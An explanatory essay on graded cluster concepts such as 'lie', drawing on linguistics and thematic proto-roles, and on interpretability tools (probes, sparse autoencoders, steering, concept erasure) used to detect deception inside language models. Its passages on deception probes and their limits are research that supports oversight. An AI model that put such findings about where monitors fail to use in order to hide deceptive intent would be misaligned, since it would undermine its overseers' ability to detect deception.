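# Graded cluster concepts and the search for crisp features inside AI models

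## Concepts in people, activations in models, and how researchers match them

Interpretability research tries to explain what an AI model does by examining its internal computation as well as its output. The motive is partly safety. Researchers who worry about AI systems deceiving people want a tool that can detect deception, manipulation or an intent to harm from a model's internal state. To build one, they have to match a concept that people use, such as "lie", with a pattern of numbers inside the model. This is easiest when the concept has a clear boundary, and many concepts that matter for safety may not have one.

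The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay devised a good test case for their 1981 study of the English word "lie". A pupil has a maths test she hasn't studied for. She believes she is well but tells her mother she is ill so that she can stay at home. Her mother takes her temperature, and the girl turns out to be ill. Did she lie?

Coleman and Kay took a typical lie to have three properties: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. The pupil's statement has only the last two. Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, gave Indonesian speakers a translated version to rate on a scale from 1 (very sure it is not a lie) through 4 (can't say) to 7 (very sure it is). The 102 people in the analysis gave it 3.27 on average, while earlier studies with speakers of other languages found averages between 4.67 and 5.95. One of Adha's respondents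 concluded that the girl was "half lying", since her words matched the facts but she had come to say them dishonestly. The scale mixes each person's verdict with their confidence in it, so a mean near 4 can come from many people who are unsure or from two groups certain of opposite answers.

If a language model took the pupil's place, a "lie detector" that tracks whether the statement is false should not go off, but one that tracks the speaker's belief or intent to deceive should. The second kind seems more useful for most safety purposes, because a dishonest speaker who happens to be right is still dishonest. But belief and intent are harder to find in a model than a topic is. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" can both be active in a system that represents "don't kill humans". The concept of lying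 could also be active in a model that is summarising a novel about a swindler. Chalmers argues that interpretability needs to recover a system's attitudes to whole propositions, such as what it takes to be true and what it has as a goal.

### The classical view and the cluster view

On the classical view, a concept has a definition made up of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The stock example is "bachelor", which applies to someone if and only if he is an unmarried man. If "lie" works like this, the pupil's case has a definite answer, and the judges disagree because some of them have the definition wrong. The view is attractive because the same conditions explain how people learn a concept, how they decide what falls under it and what it refers to. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) recounts that philosophers have produced very few definitions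 that survive counterexamples, and that they still disagree about "knowledge" decades after Edmund Gettier attacked the old definition in 1963. Psychologists also found that people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and classify them faster, which the classical view does not explain.

On the cluster view, a concept applies to a case that has enough of a set of properties, and no single property is required. A case can therefore fit a concept to a degree. The pupil, who has two of the three properties, is a weaker example of a liar than someone who also says something false.

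The properties in such a bundle are its component properties, and the single word for the whole bundle is the label. The pupil's story is a conflict case, where component properties that usually occur together do not. One problem for the cluster view is that most people hold that a dog remains a dog after surgeons have made it look like a raccoon, so counting surface properties cannot fully explain how people apply a label.

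### Activations and linear probes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation (many papers write "hidden state"), and the next layer works from it. For example, in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) study three models whose activations hold several thousand numbers each. They use the activation at the last token of a text, from a layer somewhat before the middle of the stack.

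An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in that space is another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, written w·x, gives how far the point lies along the direction. A point can lie far along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of the Matterhorn, which might score high for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak".

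A linear probe is a classifier built on this sum:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in x, and b is a constant that shifts every score by the same amount. To train a probe for lying, researchers collect texts, label each one as a lie or not, run the model on them and store the activations. Then, without changing the model, they look for values of w and b that give the lies high scores and the other texts low ones.

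Logistic regression is a common way to do this. It converts the score into a probability and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained the deception probes in *Caught in the Act* this way. A simpler method, difference of means, sets w to the average activation of the positive texts minus the average activation of the negative ones.

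Difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions for the same concept. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why. In a simplified version with two numbers per activation, truth moves the activation along (1, 0), by t = +1 for a true statement and t = −1 for a false one. An unrelated feature, such as the sentence's formality, moves it along (1, 1) by an amount f that varies between texts and averages zero. Every activation is then (t + f, f). The difference of means is (2, 0), which points exactly along truth but misclassifies some statements, because a false statement with f above 1 gets a positive score. The weights (1, −1) classify every statement correctly, because t + f − f = t, but they point 45 degrees away from the truth direction. Logistic regression tends to find weights of this kind because it is trained only to fit the labels.

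What a probe detects also depends on which properties occur together in its training texts. Marks and Tegmark compared the truth of simple sentences about cities with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them. The correlation was 0.85 for sentences without "not" but −0.63 for sentences with it, because the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe trained only on sentences without "not" might therefore detect likely text instead of truth. Similarly, falsity, disbelief and intent to deceive occur together in ordinary lies, so a probe can score highly on them by tracking any one of the three.

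Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest statements score 0.5 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest statement, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is calculated without a cut-off, the score above which a detector flags a text, so it doesn't help researchers choose one. Researchers must also label every text positive or negative beforehand, which means giving the pupil's sentence one label or the other, or dropping it from the test.

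### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labels. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few parts at a time. They hope these parts will be easier to interpret than the single numbers in an activation, which often respond to several unrelated things. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual equations, which amount to three steps.

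1. The encoder computes a score for every unit in a dictionary: z = W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc. The dictionary usually has more units than the activation has numbers.
2. A rule switches most of the units off. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, so that aᵢ = max(zᵢ, 0). Top-K keeps the k highest scores, applies ReLU to them and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the units still on: x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec. Each unit adds its own direction, in proportion to its strength.

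During training, the network learns the W's, which are tables of weights, and the b's, which are constants. With ReLU, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises using many units by adding up the strengths of all the active ones, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Top-K needs only the first term, because k already limits how many units can be on.

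An SAE feature is one unit of the dictionary, together with its direction and the inputs that activate it. Researchers name it afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and working out what they share. Zhang and colleagues infer from this practice that a direction alone does not specify a concept, and that researchers are interpreting a set of examples. They therefore define a human concept as a set of data points too. This lets them prove exact results about which concepts an SAE can capture, but membership in a set is all or nothing, so under this definition a statement cannot be partly a lie. The activation strength of an SAE feature, by contrast, varies by degree.

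### Steering and concept erasure

Researchers test whether a direction affects a model's behaviour by changing the activation and observing the output. Steering adds a direction w to the activation x, giving x + cw, where c sets the strength. When researchers at Anthropic amplified an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers drifted towards the bridge. A strong enough push disrupts almost any behaviour, so Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at strengths that produce the same side effect, measured by how far the push shifts the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences.

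Concept erasure removes a direction from a model's activations. If w has length 1, an activation x becomes x − (w·x)w, and every text then has the same position along w. If the model used that direction, its behaviour should change. Researchers can also train a new probe on the remaining activations. If it succeeds, the activations still hold information about the concept along some other direction, and researchers can repeat the procedure.

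### The linear representation hypothesis

Much of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the term's popularity to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, and state the hypothesis as "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes the hypothesis by giving each concept a vector and treating the activation as the sum of these vectors, x = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

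The strong version of this claim, that it holds for all features, already has counterexamples, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that it holds for some features, is close to unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always reply that a failed feature was not one of them. Lee and colleagues make this complaint and propose that every claim specify the model, layer, feature and texts.

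People also run the hypothesis together with three claims about a particular concept that need separate evidence:

- a linear probe can read the concept off the activations;
- the concept has one direction of its own;
- that direction drives the model's behaviour.

Reading a concept from a model's activations is the least demanding way to match the two, but the result still depends on the choice of label. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. Relabelling the same pieces as "mine" and "yours" raised accuracy to 99%. A weak probe for "lie" would therefore not show that a model lacks the relevant information, because the information might be easier to read under a different label. High accuracy also doesn't establish what a probe has found. *Decoding Task Progress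 from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, gives the example of a probe that seems to locate the robot's target but has learned only to locate a red mug, because the mug was the target throughout its training data. Researchers can detect this error by changing the target.

A concept that a linear probe can detect may be encoded in more than one direction. Boxo and colleagues had models argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, trained a probe to tell the arguments apart, erased its direction, and repeated the process. They counted 20 directions that encode deception in a small model and nearly 100 in larger ones. Some of these directions may carry style or other traits of bad arguments, so the count doesn't establish that there are a hundred kinds of deception. But it does show that a successful probe hasn't necessarily found the only direction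 that carries the information. A concept can also be linear and still need more than one dimension. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make this point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* with the days of the week, which lie on a circle in a plane that no single direction can replace.

The claim about behaviour fails most often in the direct comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker built a range of directions from a probe-like classifier to the difference of means, for truthfulness and for sentiment, and tested them at ten depths in each of three models. In 59 of the 60 combinations of concept, depth and model, the best direction for probing was not the best for steering. Steering worked better with directions nearer the difference of means. The toy example shows how this can happen. Adding the perfect classifier's weights, (1, −1), to an activation raises truth by 2 but also lowers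 formality by 1. Yao and colleagues give a more general reason, which is that a steering vector is a displacement and a probe is a set of weights, and these change in opposite ways when the units change. Switching from metres to centimetres makes the numerical value of a displacement a hundred times larger, so the weight must become a hundred times smaller to give the same score.

Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used SAE features to analyze a truth probe for the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that most affected the model's answers. Removing features in both groups flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features only in the probe-aligned group and 1% for random features. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), interventions along domain-specific truth directions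 mostly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers, while interventions along the general truth direction slightly weakened it. The effects were small, but a direction good enough for monitoring can evidently still reduce the model's preference for correct answers when used to intervene.

All three claims assume there is a definite concept to look for. If "lie", "harm" and "consent" are cluster concepts, should researchers expect to find a direction for the label, separate directions for its component properties, or neither? And what should a detector report when a case has some of those properties but not others, as the pupil's did?

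## Thematic roles as bundles of properties

Linguists have worked out one pair of cluster concepts, "agent" and "patient", in unusual detail. In "Janine ate the custard", Janine is the agent, who does something, and the custard is the patient, which undergoes it. Agent and patient are thematic roles, the parts that participants play in the event a verb describes. Other traditional roles include the experiencer (someone who sees or fears something), the instrument (something a person uses) and the recipient. The phrases that refer to the participants are called the verb's arguments.

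Linguists use thematic roles to explain grammar. When a verb describes someone acting on a thing and changing it, as "break" and "kill" do, many languages make the agent the subject and the patient the object. With a short list of roles, one rule ("agents are subjects") could cover thousands of verbs, but many subjects aren't agents. In the linguist Scott DeLancey's examples "My dog broke an egg", "My dog needs an egg" and "My dog likes eggs", the dog is always the subject but does something only in the first.

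### Why fixed lists of roles failed

A fixed list of roles works only if each role has a clear definition and every argument fits one of the roles. Rissman and Majid (2019), in *Thematic roles*, show how hard it is to define "instrument". They list nine sentences that each contain something like an instrument, including ones in which Janine eats custard with a spoon, Wanda accidentally draws on her shirt with a marker, Carlos carries milk in a bucket, Anita goes to Amsterdam by train, and a program completes an algorithm in five seconds. A definition that requires deliberate use excludes the marker, and one that requires a human user excludes the program. They challenge readers to find anything that all nine instruments share and other participants lack.

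Linguists who want clean boundaries can split a role into narrower ones, but it's hard to know where to stop. David Dowty called this role fragmentation. A hugger and a lover are both subjects, but they aren't agents in the same way, and giving each a separate role leads to about as many roles as verbs. Norbert Hornstein makes this point in the blog post *What are theta roles for?* (2015) ("theta role" is another name for a thematic role). He adds that some verbs give no basis for assigning their arguments different roles, as in "Carnegie Hall faces the Carnegie Deli".

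People who build databases of English face the same choice. Gotsoulia's *An Abstract Schema for Representing Semantic Roles and Modelling the Syntax-Semantics Interface* compares two of them. PropBank, a corpus of Wall Street Journal text, numbers each verb's arguments. Its label Arg2 has no single meaning, since it covers the instrument of "break", the beneficiary of "provide" and the source in "buy". FrameNet defines its roles separately for each of more than 960 kinds of situation, which makes them hard to generalise from one kind to another.

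### Dowty's two bundles

In 1991 Dowty gave up on definitions and proposed two bundles of properties instead, the Proto-Agent and the Proto-Patient. (The names allude to prototypes, an idea from the psychology of concepts.) Levin (2019), in *On Dowty’s ‘Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection’*, sets out his two lists, which come to this:

| Proto-Agent properties | Proto-Patient properties |
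|---|---|
| chooses to be involved in the event (volition) | changes state |
| is sentient or perceives something | is an incremental theme |
| causes an event or a change in another participant | feels the causal effect of another participant |
| moves relative to another participant | stays still relative to another participant |
| (exists independently of the event) | (does not exist independently of the event, or at all) |

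An incremental theme is a participant whose parts measure the progress of the event. When Janine has eaten half the custard, the eating is half over. Dowty added the brackets because he wasn't sure that existence affects the choice of subject.

A property counts only if the verb entails it, meaning the property holds in every use of the verb. Gotsoulia illustrates this with "slap" and "awaken". If Mary slapped John, he presumably felt it, but she can also slap a table, so "slap" doesn't entail that its object is sentient. "Awaken" does, because only sentient things can be awakened.

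An argument can have all, some or none of the properties in a bundle, and it can have some from each bundle. "Assassinate" entails every Proto-Agent property of its subject, so that subject is about as clear an agent as there is. The traditional roles become names for common combinations of properties. An instrument causes something and moves but isn't sentient, while an experiencer is sentient but doesn't choose or cause anything.

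Under Dowty's Argument Selection Principle, the argument with the most Proto-Agent properties becomes the subject, and the one with the most Proto-Patient properties becomes the object. If two arguments have about the same number of these properties, either can be the subject.

The verb "build" is a clear case. In "Kim built a shed", Kim has all the Proto-Agent properties and none of the Proto-Patient ones, and the reverse is true of the shed.

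"See" is a weaker case because, leaving existence aside, the person who sees something has only one Proto-Agent property, sentience. The verb doesn't entail that they chose to look or that they caused anything. The thing they see has none of these properties, so the seer is the subject, even though linguists often call the seer an experiencer and not an agent.

"Fear" and "frighten" can describe the same situation with the arguments swapped, as in "Mary fears dogs" and "Dogs frighten Mary". Mary is sentient and the dogs cause her fear, so each has one Proto-Agent property and either can be the subject. "Frighten" can also describe an event, as in "The bang frightened Mary", where Mary becomes afraid. Mary and the bang still have one Proto-Agent property each, but Mary also changes state, which is a Proto-Patient property, so she is the object.

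"Kim and Sandy hugged" entails that both took part by choice. "Kim hugged Sandy" entails this only of Kim, since Sandy may have just stood there. Taking part by choice is enough to make Kim the subject. This is a problem for theories with an all-or-nothing agent role, because Sandy must count as either an agent or not an agent in the second sentence. "Collide" shows the same pattern with movement. If Kim and Sandy collided, both were moving, but if Kim collided with Sandy, Sandy may have been standing still.

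### Roles that exist only as summaries

Dowty doesn't assign the role of Proto-Agent or Proto-Patient to any argument. Levin points out that his grammatical rules never mention these labels and only compare the arguments' component properties. "Proto-Agent" is a linguist's summary of the properties that make an argument more likely to be a subject. Some later linguists did treat the two as real roles, but Dowty's version doesn't need them to be. If "lie" is similar, a person or a model could sort lies from honest statements using falsity, belief and intent, without an internal representation of "lie" itself.

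The Argument Selection Principle compares two arguments of the same verb, so Dowty never has to decide how many properties make an agent. The seer becomes the subject of "see" with only one agent property because the thing seen has none. A lie detector, however, usually has to judge a single statement, so it needs a cut-off, which Dowty's theory doesn't supply.

Dowty also allowed the component properties to come in degrees. His example was sentience, with computers and intelligent animals as in-between cases. He didn't think this hurt his theory, because he took sentience, causation and the rest to be distinctions in the world that matter to people whatever language they speak, and he saw no reason why such distinctions must have sharp edges. That seems a fair defence of a theory of grammar, but breaking a label into graded properties doesn't get rid of vagueness. A participant can be a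 marginal agent because it has only two properties out of five or because it is only somewhat sentient, and a count of yes-or-no properties captures only the first case.

### Objections to counting

Counting the properties makes most sense if they are independent, but they aren't. Volition requires sentience, and Dowty himself noted that the other four Proto-Agent properties all presuppose independent existence. These dependencies reduce the possible combinations of the five yes-or-no properties from 32 to 13, and any participant with volition scores at least three. To show that the properties are distinct, Dowty looked for verbs that entail only one of them. The object of "need", for instance, has only the property of not existing independently, since people can need a house that nobody has built. Such verbs are good evidence for the distinctions, but they don't show that each property deserves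 a full point.

Some properties in one bundle also depend on properties in the other. If one participant causes a change, another must undergo it, and Levin reports that three Proto-Agent properties are paired with Proto-Patient properties in this way. The pairs suggest why Dowty's properties cluster as they do, which critics had complained he left unexplained. Anthony Davis and Jean-Pierre Koenig proposed that these three Proto-Agent properties might all be forms of control over how a situation unfolds, and Beatrice Primus later traced the pairs to causation. If either proposal is right, the list of agent properties is less arbitrary than it looks.

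Counting also gives every property the same weight. Dowty conceded that causation probably matters most for subjects, and being an incremental theme for objects. Davis and Koenig replaced the count with a ranking, and they argue that the number of properties then makes no difference. In their ranking, an argument that causes something is always the subject. Sentience and volition matter only for verbs without a cause, and motion matters only when sentience and volition are absent too.

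Linguists divide verbs with a single argument into those whose subject behaves grammatically like an agent, such as "run", and those whose subject behaves like a patient, such as "die" and "arrive". A computer formalisation of Dowty's paper, *Thematic Proto-Roles and Argument Selection*, shows that counting properties puts "arrive" in the wrong group, because someone who arrives has two Proto-Agent properties (movement and independent existence) and only one Proto-Patient property (a change of state). Ranking the properties gets the verb right because arriving entails neither volition nor causation. Dowty had a separate proposal for verbs of this kind, based on volition and on whether the event has an endpoint, and it also gets "arrive" right. The example is therefore stronger evidence against extending the count to every verb than against Dowty's own use of it.

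The principle also doesn't predict which verbs take a direct object. It picks the subject and object of a verb that has both, but it doesn't predict that "kill" takes an object while "rely" needs "on".

### Other ways to combine the properties

Davis and Koenig's ranking keeps most of Dowty's properties, though they also treat the Proto-Agent as a real label that grammatical rules can refer to. In *Linking by Types in the Hierarchical Lexicon*, Davis models verb meaning with a hierarchy of word classes instead of a list of roles. Primus argues that the number of properties still matters for case marking and agreement, while word order reflects which participant depends on the other. She also adds a third bundle for recipients, as in "give", which mixes Proto-Agent and Proto-Patient properties.

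Grimm (2011), in *Semantics of Case*, drops the Proto-Patient list and uses a single set of agentive properties: volition, sentience, instigation, motion and persistence. A verb either entails each property or leaves it unspecified, and a patient is an argument with few of them. Persistence, which replaces the idea of being affected, covers whether a thing exists and whether it keeps its qualities, at the beginning and at the end of the event. The object of "build" exists only at the end and the object of "destroy" only at the beginning. The object of "move" exists throughout but changes location, and the object of "see" needn't change. Grimm can therefore distinguish no change, partial change and total change, while Dowty has only affected and unaffected.

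Grimm then orders the combinations by inclusion, forming a lattice. One participant is more agent-like than another only if it has all of the other's properties and at least one more. Something that moves and instigates an event outranks something that only moves, but neither sentience alone nor motion alone outranks the other. Each case marker (an ending or particle that signals a noun's role) covers a connected region of the lattice. In Hindi, for example, the choice of marker can depend on a single property. "Ram" takes the marker "ne" in "Ram coughed" if he coughed on purpose, and goes without it otherwise.

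Counting, ranking and inclusion agree on clear cases but can give different results when each of two statements has a property the other lacks. The pupil who meant to deceive her mother but accidentally told the truth has two of Coleman and Kay's three properties of a lie, and so does someone who knowingly says something false without meaning to deceive anyone. Counting scores the two statements equally. Ranking places the one with the more important property higher. Under inclusion, neither is more of a lie than the other, because neither has all of the other's properties. Calling "lie" a cluster concept therefore doesn't settle what score a detector should give.

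### Evidence from ratings

In *Thematic role properties of subjects and objects* (2006), Edward Kako reports five rating experiments testing whether ordinary speakers associate Dowty's properties with subjects and objects. In the first two, which used real verbs, participants rated subjects as more agent-like and objects as more patient-like. They did the same in the third, where the verbs as well as the nouns were nonsense, as in "The rom mecked the zarg". In the fourth, a control, subjects and objects didn't differ on irrelevant properties such as being liquid, so participants weren't just rating subjects higher on everything. In the fifth, Kako gave objects to verbs that don't allow them, such as "fall" and "erupt". The ratings followed the same pattern, and participants adjusted the verb's meaning to fit the sentence.

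Nonsense verbs have no meaning and so can't entail anything, which means participants must have inferred the properties from grammatical position. This is consistent with both bundles and discrete roles, because two different routes would give the same ratings. A participant might go straight from "subject" to "probably chose, probably caused something", or might first conclude that the rom is an agent, in the all-or-nothing sense, and then fill in what agents are usually like.

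Reisinger, Rudinger and colleagues (2015), in *Semantic Proto-Roles*, moved from invented sentences to real ones. They first repeated one of Kako's experiments online with 16 people, using his twelve verbs and made-up nouns, and broadly replicated his results. They then picked one annotator, who had agreed well with the others in a pilot, to spend close to 350 hours rating more than 9,000 arguments of nearly 5,000 verb occurrences in PropBank sentences. For each argument, the annotator answered questions such as how likely the participant was to have chosen to be involved, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Researchers later probed language models for these ratings.

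Subjects again scored higher on Proto-Agent properties, and causing the event was the best predictor. Contrary to expectation, subjects were more likely than objects to be stationary. But Reisinger and colleagues had asked only whether a participant was stationary, while Dowty's property is being stationary relative to another participant.

They also found about 800 different combinations of properties, most of them rare. If there were only a few discrete roles, a few combinations should cover nearly everything. The verb "kill" illustrates this variety. An assassin who killed a judge got a 5 for choosing, awareness and sentience. An antibody that kills a cell got a 1 for each of those properties. An untrained woman who killed a client in a botched job got a 2 for choosing, a 3 for awareness and a 5 for sentience. All three killers got a 5 for causing the event. VerbNet, another database of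 English verbs, labels all three "Agent", defined as someone or something that acts intentionally or consciously, which doesn't fit the antibody.

The figure of 800 probably overstates the case against discrete roles. The annotator's agreement with five others averaged 0.576 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the ratings contain a fair amount of noise. If one answer in ten were wrong at random, about 69% of arguments would have at least one error across the eleven properties, and many of those errors would create a new, rare combination. The ratings also describe participants in context, while Dowty's theory is about what verbs entail, so a rating can reflect the participant rather than the verb, as when an antibody is rated not sentient.

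The same data partly support the traditional agent role. Reisinger and colleagues averaged the ratings of 1,546 arguments that VerbNet labels as agents, leaving out questions that didn't apply. The averages for causing, choosing, awareness and sentience were all 4.8 or 4.9, so most agents in newspaper text are very typical, even if some are borderline.

### Do bundles predict grammar better than discrete roles?

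White, Reisinger and colleagues (2016) compared the two approaches in *Computational linking theory* by training simple classifiers to predict whether an argument was a subject, an object or an oblique (a phrase with a preposition, such as "on all cars"). Some classifiers used the argument's discrete role and others used its property ratings. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine the share of predictions that were right with the share of actual cases the classifier found, with 1 being perfect. VerbNet covers only part of the data, so its roles have a separate comparison.

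| Argument | PropBank labels, all data | Properties, all data | VerbNet roles, subset | Properties, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Object | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Oblique | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The discrete roles outperformed the properties in every comparison. The margins were mostly small for subjects and objects, and PropBank has an advantage because its labels group together arguments that behave alike grammatically even when their meanings differ. VerbNet's roles are closer to what Dowty was arguing against, and they outperformed the properties by only 0.02 for subjects and 0.01 for objects. The large gap was for obliques. White and colleagues suggest that Dowty's properties may be too few to tell objects from obliques, since he chose them to separate subjects from everything else. They also suggest that a classifier that gives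 each property one weight can't represent a category made up of several clusters.

These scores come from classifiers that used information about the sentence's other arguments. Classifiers that used information about each argument alone did worse on the full data for subjects and objects, and their score for obliques fell to 0.09 with the property ratings. This fits Dowty's idea that arguments compete for positions.

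To follow up the suggestion about clusters, the team built a mixture model called the semantic proto-role linking model. It assumes a small number of proto-roles, each with a profile that gives a typical rating for every property and the chance that the property applies at all. The model uses the ratings to estimate these profiles, how strongly each argument of each verb is associated with each proto-role, and which grammatical positions each proto-role tends to occupy. The researchers choose only the number of proto-roles.

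In *The Semantic Proto-Role Linking Model*, White, Rawlins and Van Durme (2017) tried different numbers of proto-roles, from two to six. One profile closely matched Dowty's Proto-Agent every time, but none matched his Proto-Patient in the same way. They report that with six proto-roles, the Proto-Patient split into at least four profiles. One contains the objects of "sign" and "want", and another contains the objects of "reduce" and "slash". A third contains subjects, as in "Junk bonds also recovered". The fourth includes amounts, as in a share price that "lost 1/4", which may partly reflect the Wall Street Journal's subject matter. The remaining profile is a second kind of agent for abstract subjects, such as a company that restructures.

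The model assumes a fixed number of roles, so it can't show whether roles are discrete. It does suggest that labels from the same theory can differ a lot. "Agent" looks like one bundle with a clear centre, while "patient" looks like a single word for several bundles. "Lie" and "harm" could differ in this way too, so researchers would have to check each label separately.

### The case for discrete roles

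The best evidence for a discrete agent role comes from outside grammar. Rissman and Majid describe an experiment by Hafri, Papafragou and Trueswell, who showed adults pictures of events, such as a girl pushing a boy, for as little as 37 milliseconds. The adults could still say who was acting on whom more often than chance. In a follow-up, viewers only had to find a person of a given gender or shirt colour. They were slower when that person's role had changed since the previous picture, from agent to patient or vice versa. People apparently sort those involved in an event into agents and patients even when the task doesn't require it. Rissman and Majid conclude that there is strong evidence for general agent and patient categories but only weak evidence for an instrument category.

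Hornstein argues that a child learning grammar needs a rule such as "agents are subjects" before knowing what most verbs mean, but one works out a proto-role from a verb's meaning. A few coarse roles that the child can see in a scene would be enough to get started, even if they didn't cover every verb. Hornstein thinks even his dog could tell doers from the things they act on. Linguists who favour proto-roles replied in the comments that causation, volition and movement seem at least as easy to see as agenthood, and that children may well use them to recognise agents. Even if Hornstein is right about children, adults could still choose subjects by comparing properties.

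The picture experiments are harder for Dowty's followers to set aside. They suggest that people represent the label as well as its component properties, even if no grammatical rule depends on it. But a girl pushing a boy is a clear case, and quick answers about clear cases don't show that the category has a sharp boundary. Testing that would take experiments on in-between cases, like those psychologists have run on categories such as "bird". Rissman and Majid report that researchers have mostly not done this for thematic roles, because no everyday word matches them. The ordinary English word "agent" is only loosely connected to the linguists' category, so an experimenter can't just ask people how good an agent the antibody is, the way they can ask how good an example of a lie or a harm something is.

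## Four reasons a concept can look graded

When people rate how well a word such as "lie" fits a case, the average can fall in the middle of the scale for four reasons. The case may meet only some of several criteria. The word may depend on one quantity that varies by degree. The word may be vague, so that nobody can find a sharp boundary. Or each person may draw a sharp boundary in a different place.

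Solitaire meets some criteria for being a game but not others. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, point out that, like most games, it has rules and people play it for amusement, but it has no competitive element. Someone can be sure of all this and still call solitaire a poor example of a game.

A single quantity can vary by degree and still have an exact cut-off. If the pass mark on an exam is 50, a student with 70 and a student with 55 both pass, although the first did better. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, uses his own students to show that a teacher can grade people and pass or fail them on the same basis.

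"Heap" is vague. If someone takes grains of sand from a heap one at a time, eventually no heap is left, but no single grain seems to make the difference. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox. Some, including Timothy Williamson, hold that there is an exact boundary but nobody can know where it is. Hampton doubts that there is one, because it is hard to see how a word like "tall" could have become attached to one exact height.

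A concept can look graded because people disagree about where its boundary lies. Suppose six of ten teachers set the pass mark at 50 and the other four set it at 60. A student with 55 passes with 60% of the teachers, though none of them is in doubt. *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) gives the real case of a person with one form of colour blindness, who may consistently call a light a different colour from the one most people see, though neither side feels unsure.

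The concept "sport" looks graded for all four reasons. Chess has competition and rules but no physical exertion. Exertion varies by degree, no exact amount of it turns a walk into a sport, and people disagree about how much it matters. Hampton imagines a sample in which 60% of people call chess a sport. Like the middling ratings of the pupil's story, this figure could come from many people being unsure or from two groups who are certain of opposite answers.

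### The cluster model as a formula

The cluster view has a simple mathematical form:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is how fully a case has one component property, from 0 to 1, and each w is that property's weight. The score can itself be the degree of membership. If there is a cut-off c, the label applies when the score is at least c.

Suppose Ann gives exertion a weight of 3, competition 2 and rules 1. Chess rates 0 for exertion and 1 for each of the other two, so it scores 3. Hiking rates 0.8 for exertion and 0 for the others, so it scores 2.4. With a cut-off of 3, Ann counts chess as a sport but not hiking. Ben gives exertion a weight of 5, competition 1 and rules 0, so for him chess scores 1 and hiking scores 4. Cara shares Ann's weights but has a cut-off of 2, so she counts both as sports.

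Each reason for a middling score affects a different part of the formula. When a case meets only some of several criteria, some of the p's are 1 and others are 0. When a quantity varies by degree, a p takes values in between. When a concept is vague, c has no exact value, and when people disagree, they have different w's or c's.

Strict definitions also fit the formula. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, recalls serving on a London jury in a trial for receiving stolen goods. The judge explained that someone must have already stolen the property, the accused must have had it, and the accused must have known it was stolen. If each condition has a weight of 1 and the cut-off is 3, the formula gives the legal definition. Lowering the cut-off to 2 makes it a cluster concept, because no single condition is then necessary, but the boundary is still sharp. Dowty's count of proto-role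 properties is the same sum with every weight set to 1.

### Family resemblance and typicality

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in 1953 that the things a word refers to needn't have any one feature in common. His example was games, which he thought were related by overlapping similarities, like members of a family. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, represent the idea with four items made up of the elements AB, BC, CD and DE. Each item shares an element with the next, but AB and DE share nothing. (The weighted sum simplifies this, since a simple count of elements would also admit AD.)

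To test whether everyday categories have this structure, Rosch and Mervis chose 20 items from each of six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. The furniture ranged from "chair" to "telephone". They gave 400 students six items each, one per category, and a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. Two judges then removed clearly false attributes. When an attribute listed for one item obviously applied to another, they added it to that item too.

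Each attribute's weight was the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20. An item's family resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights. Rosch and Mervis compared these scores with typicality ratings from an earlier study in which people rated how well each item fitted their idea or image of the category. The rank correlations, for which 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Replacing the weights with their logarithms made little difference.

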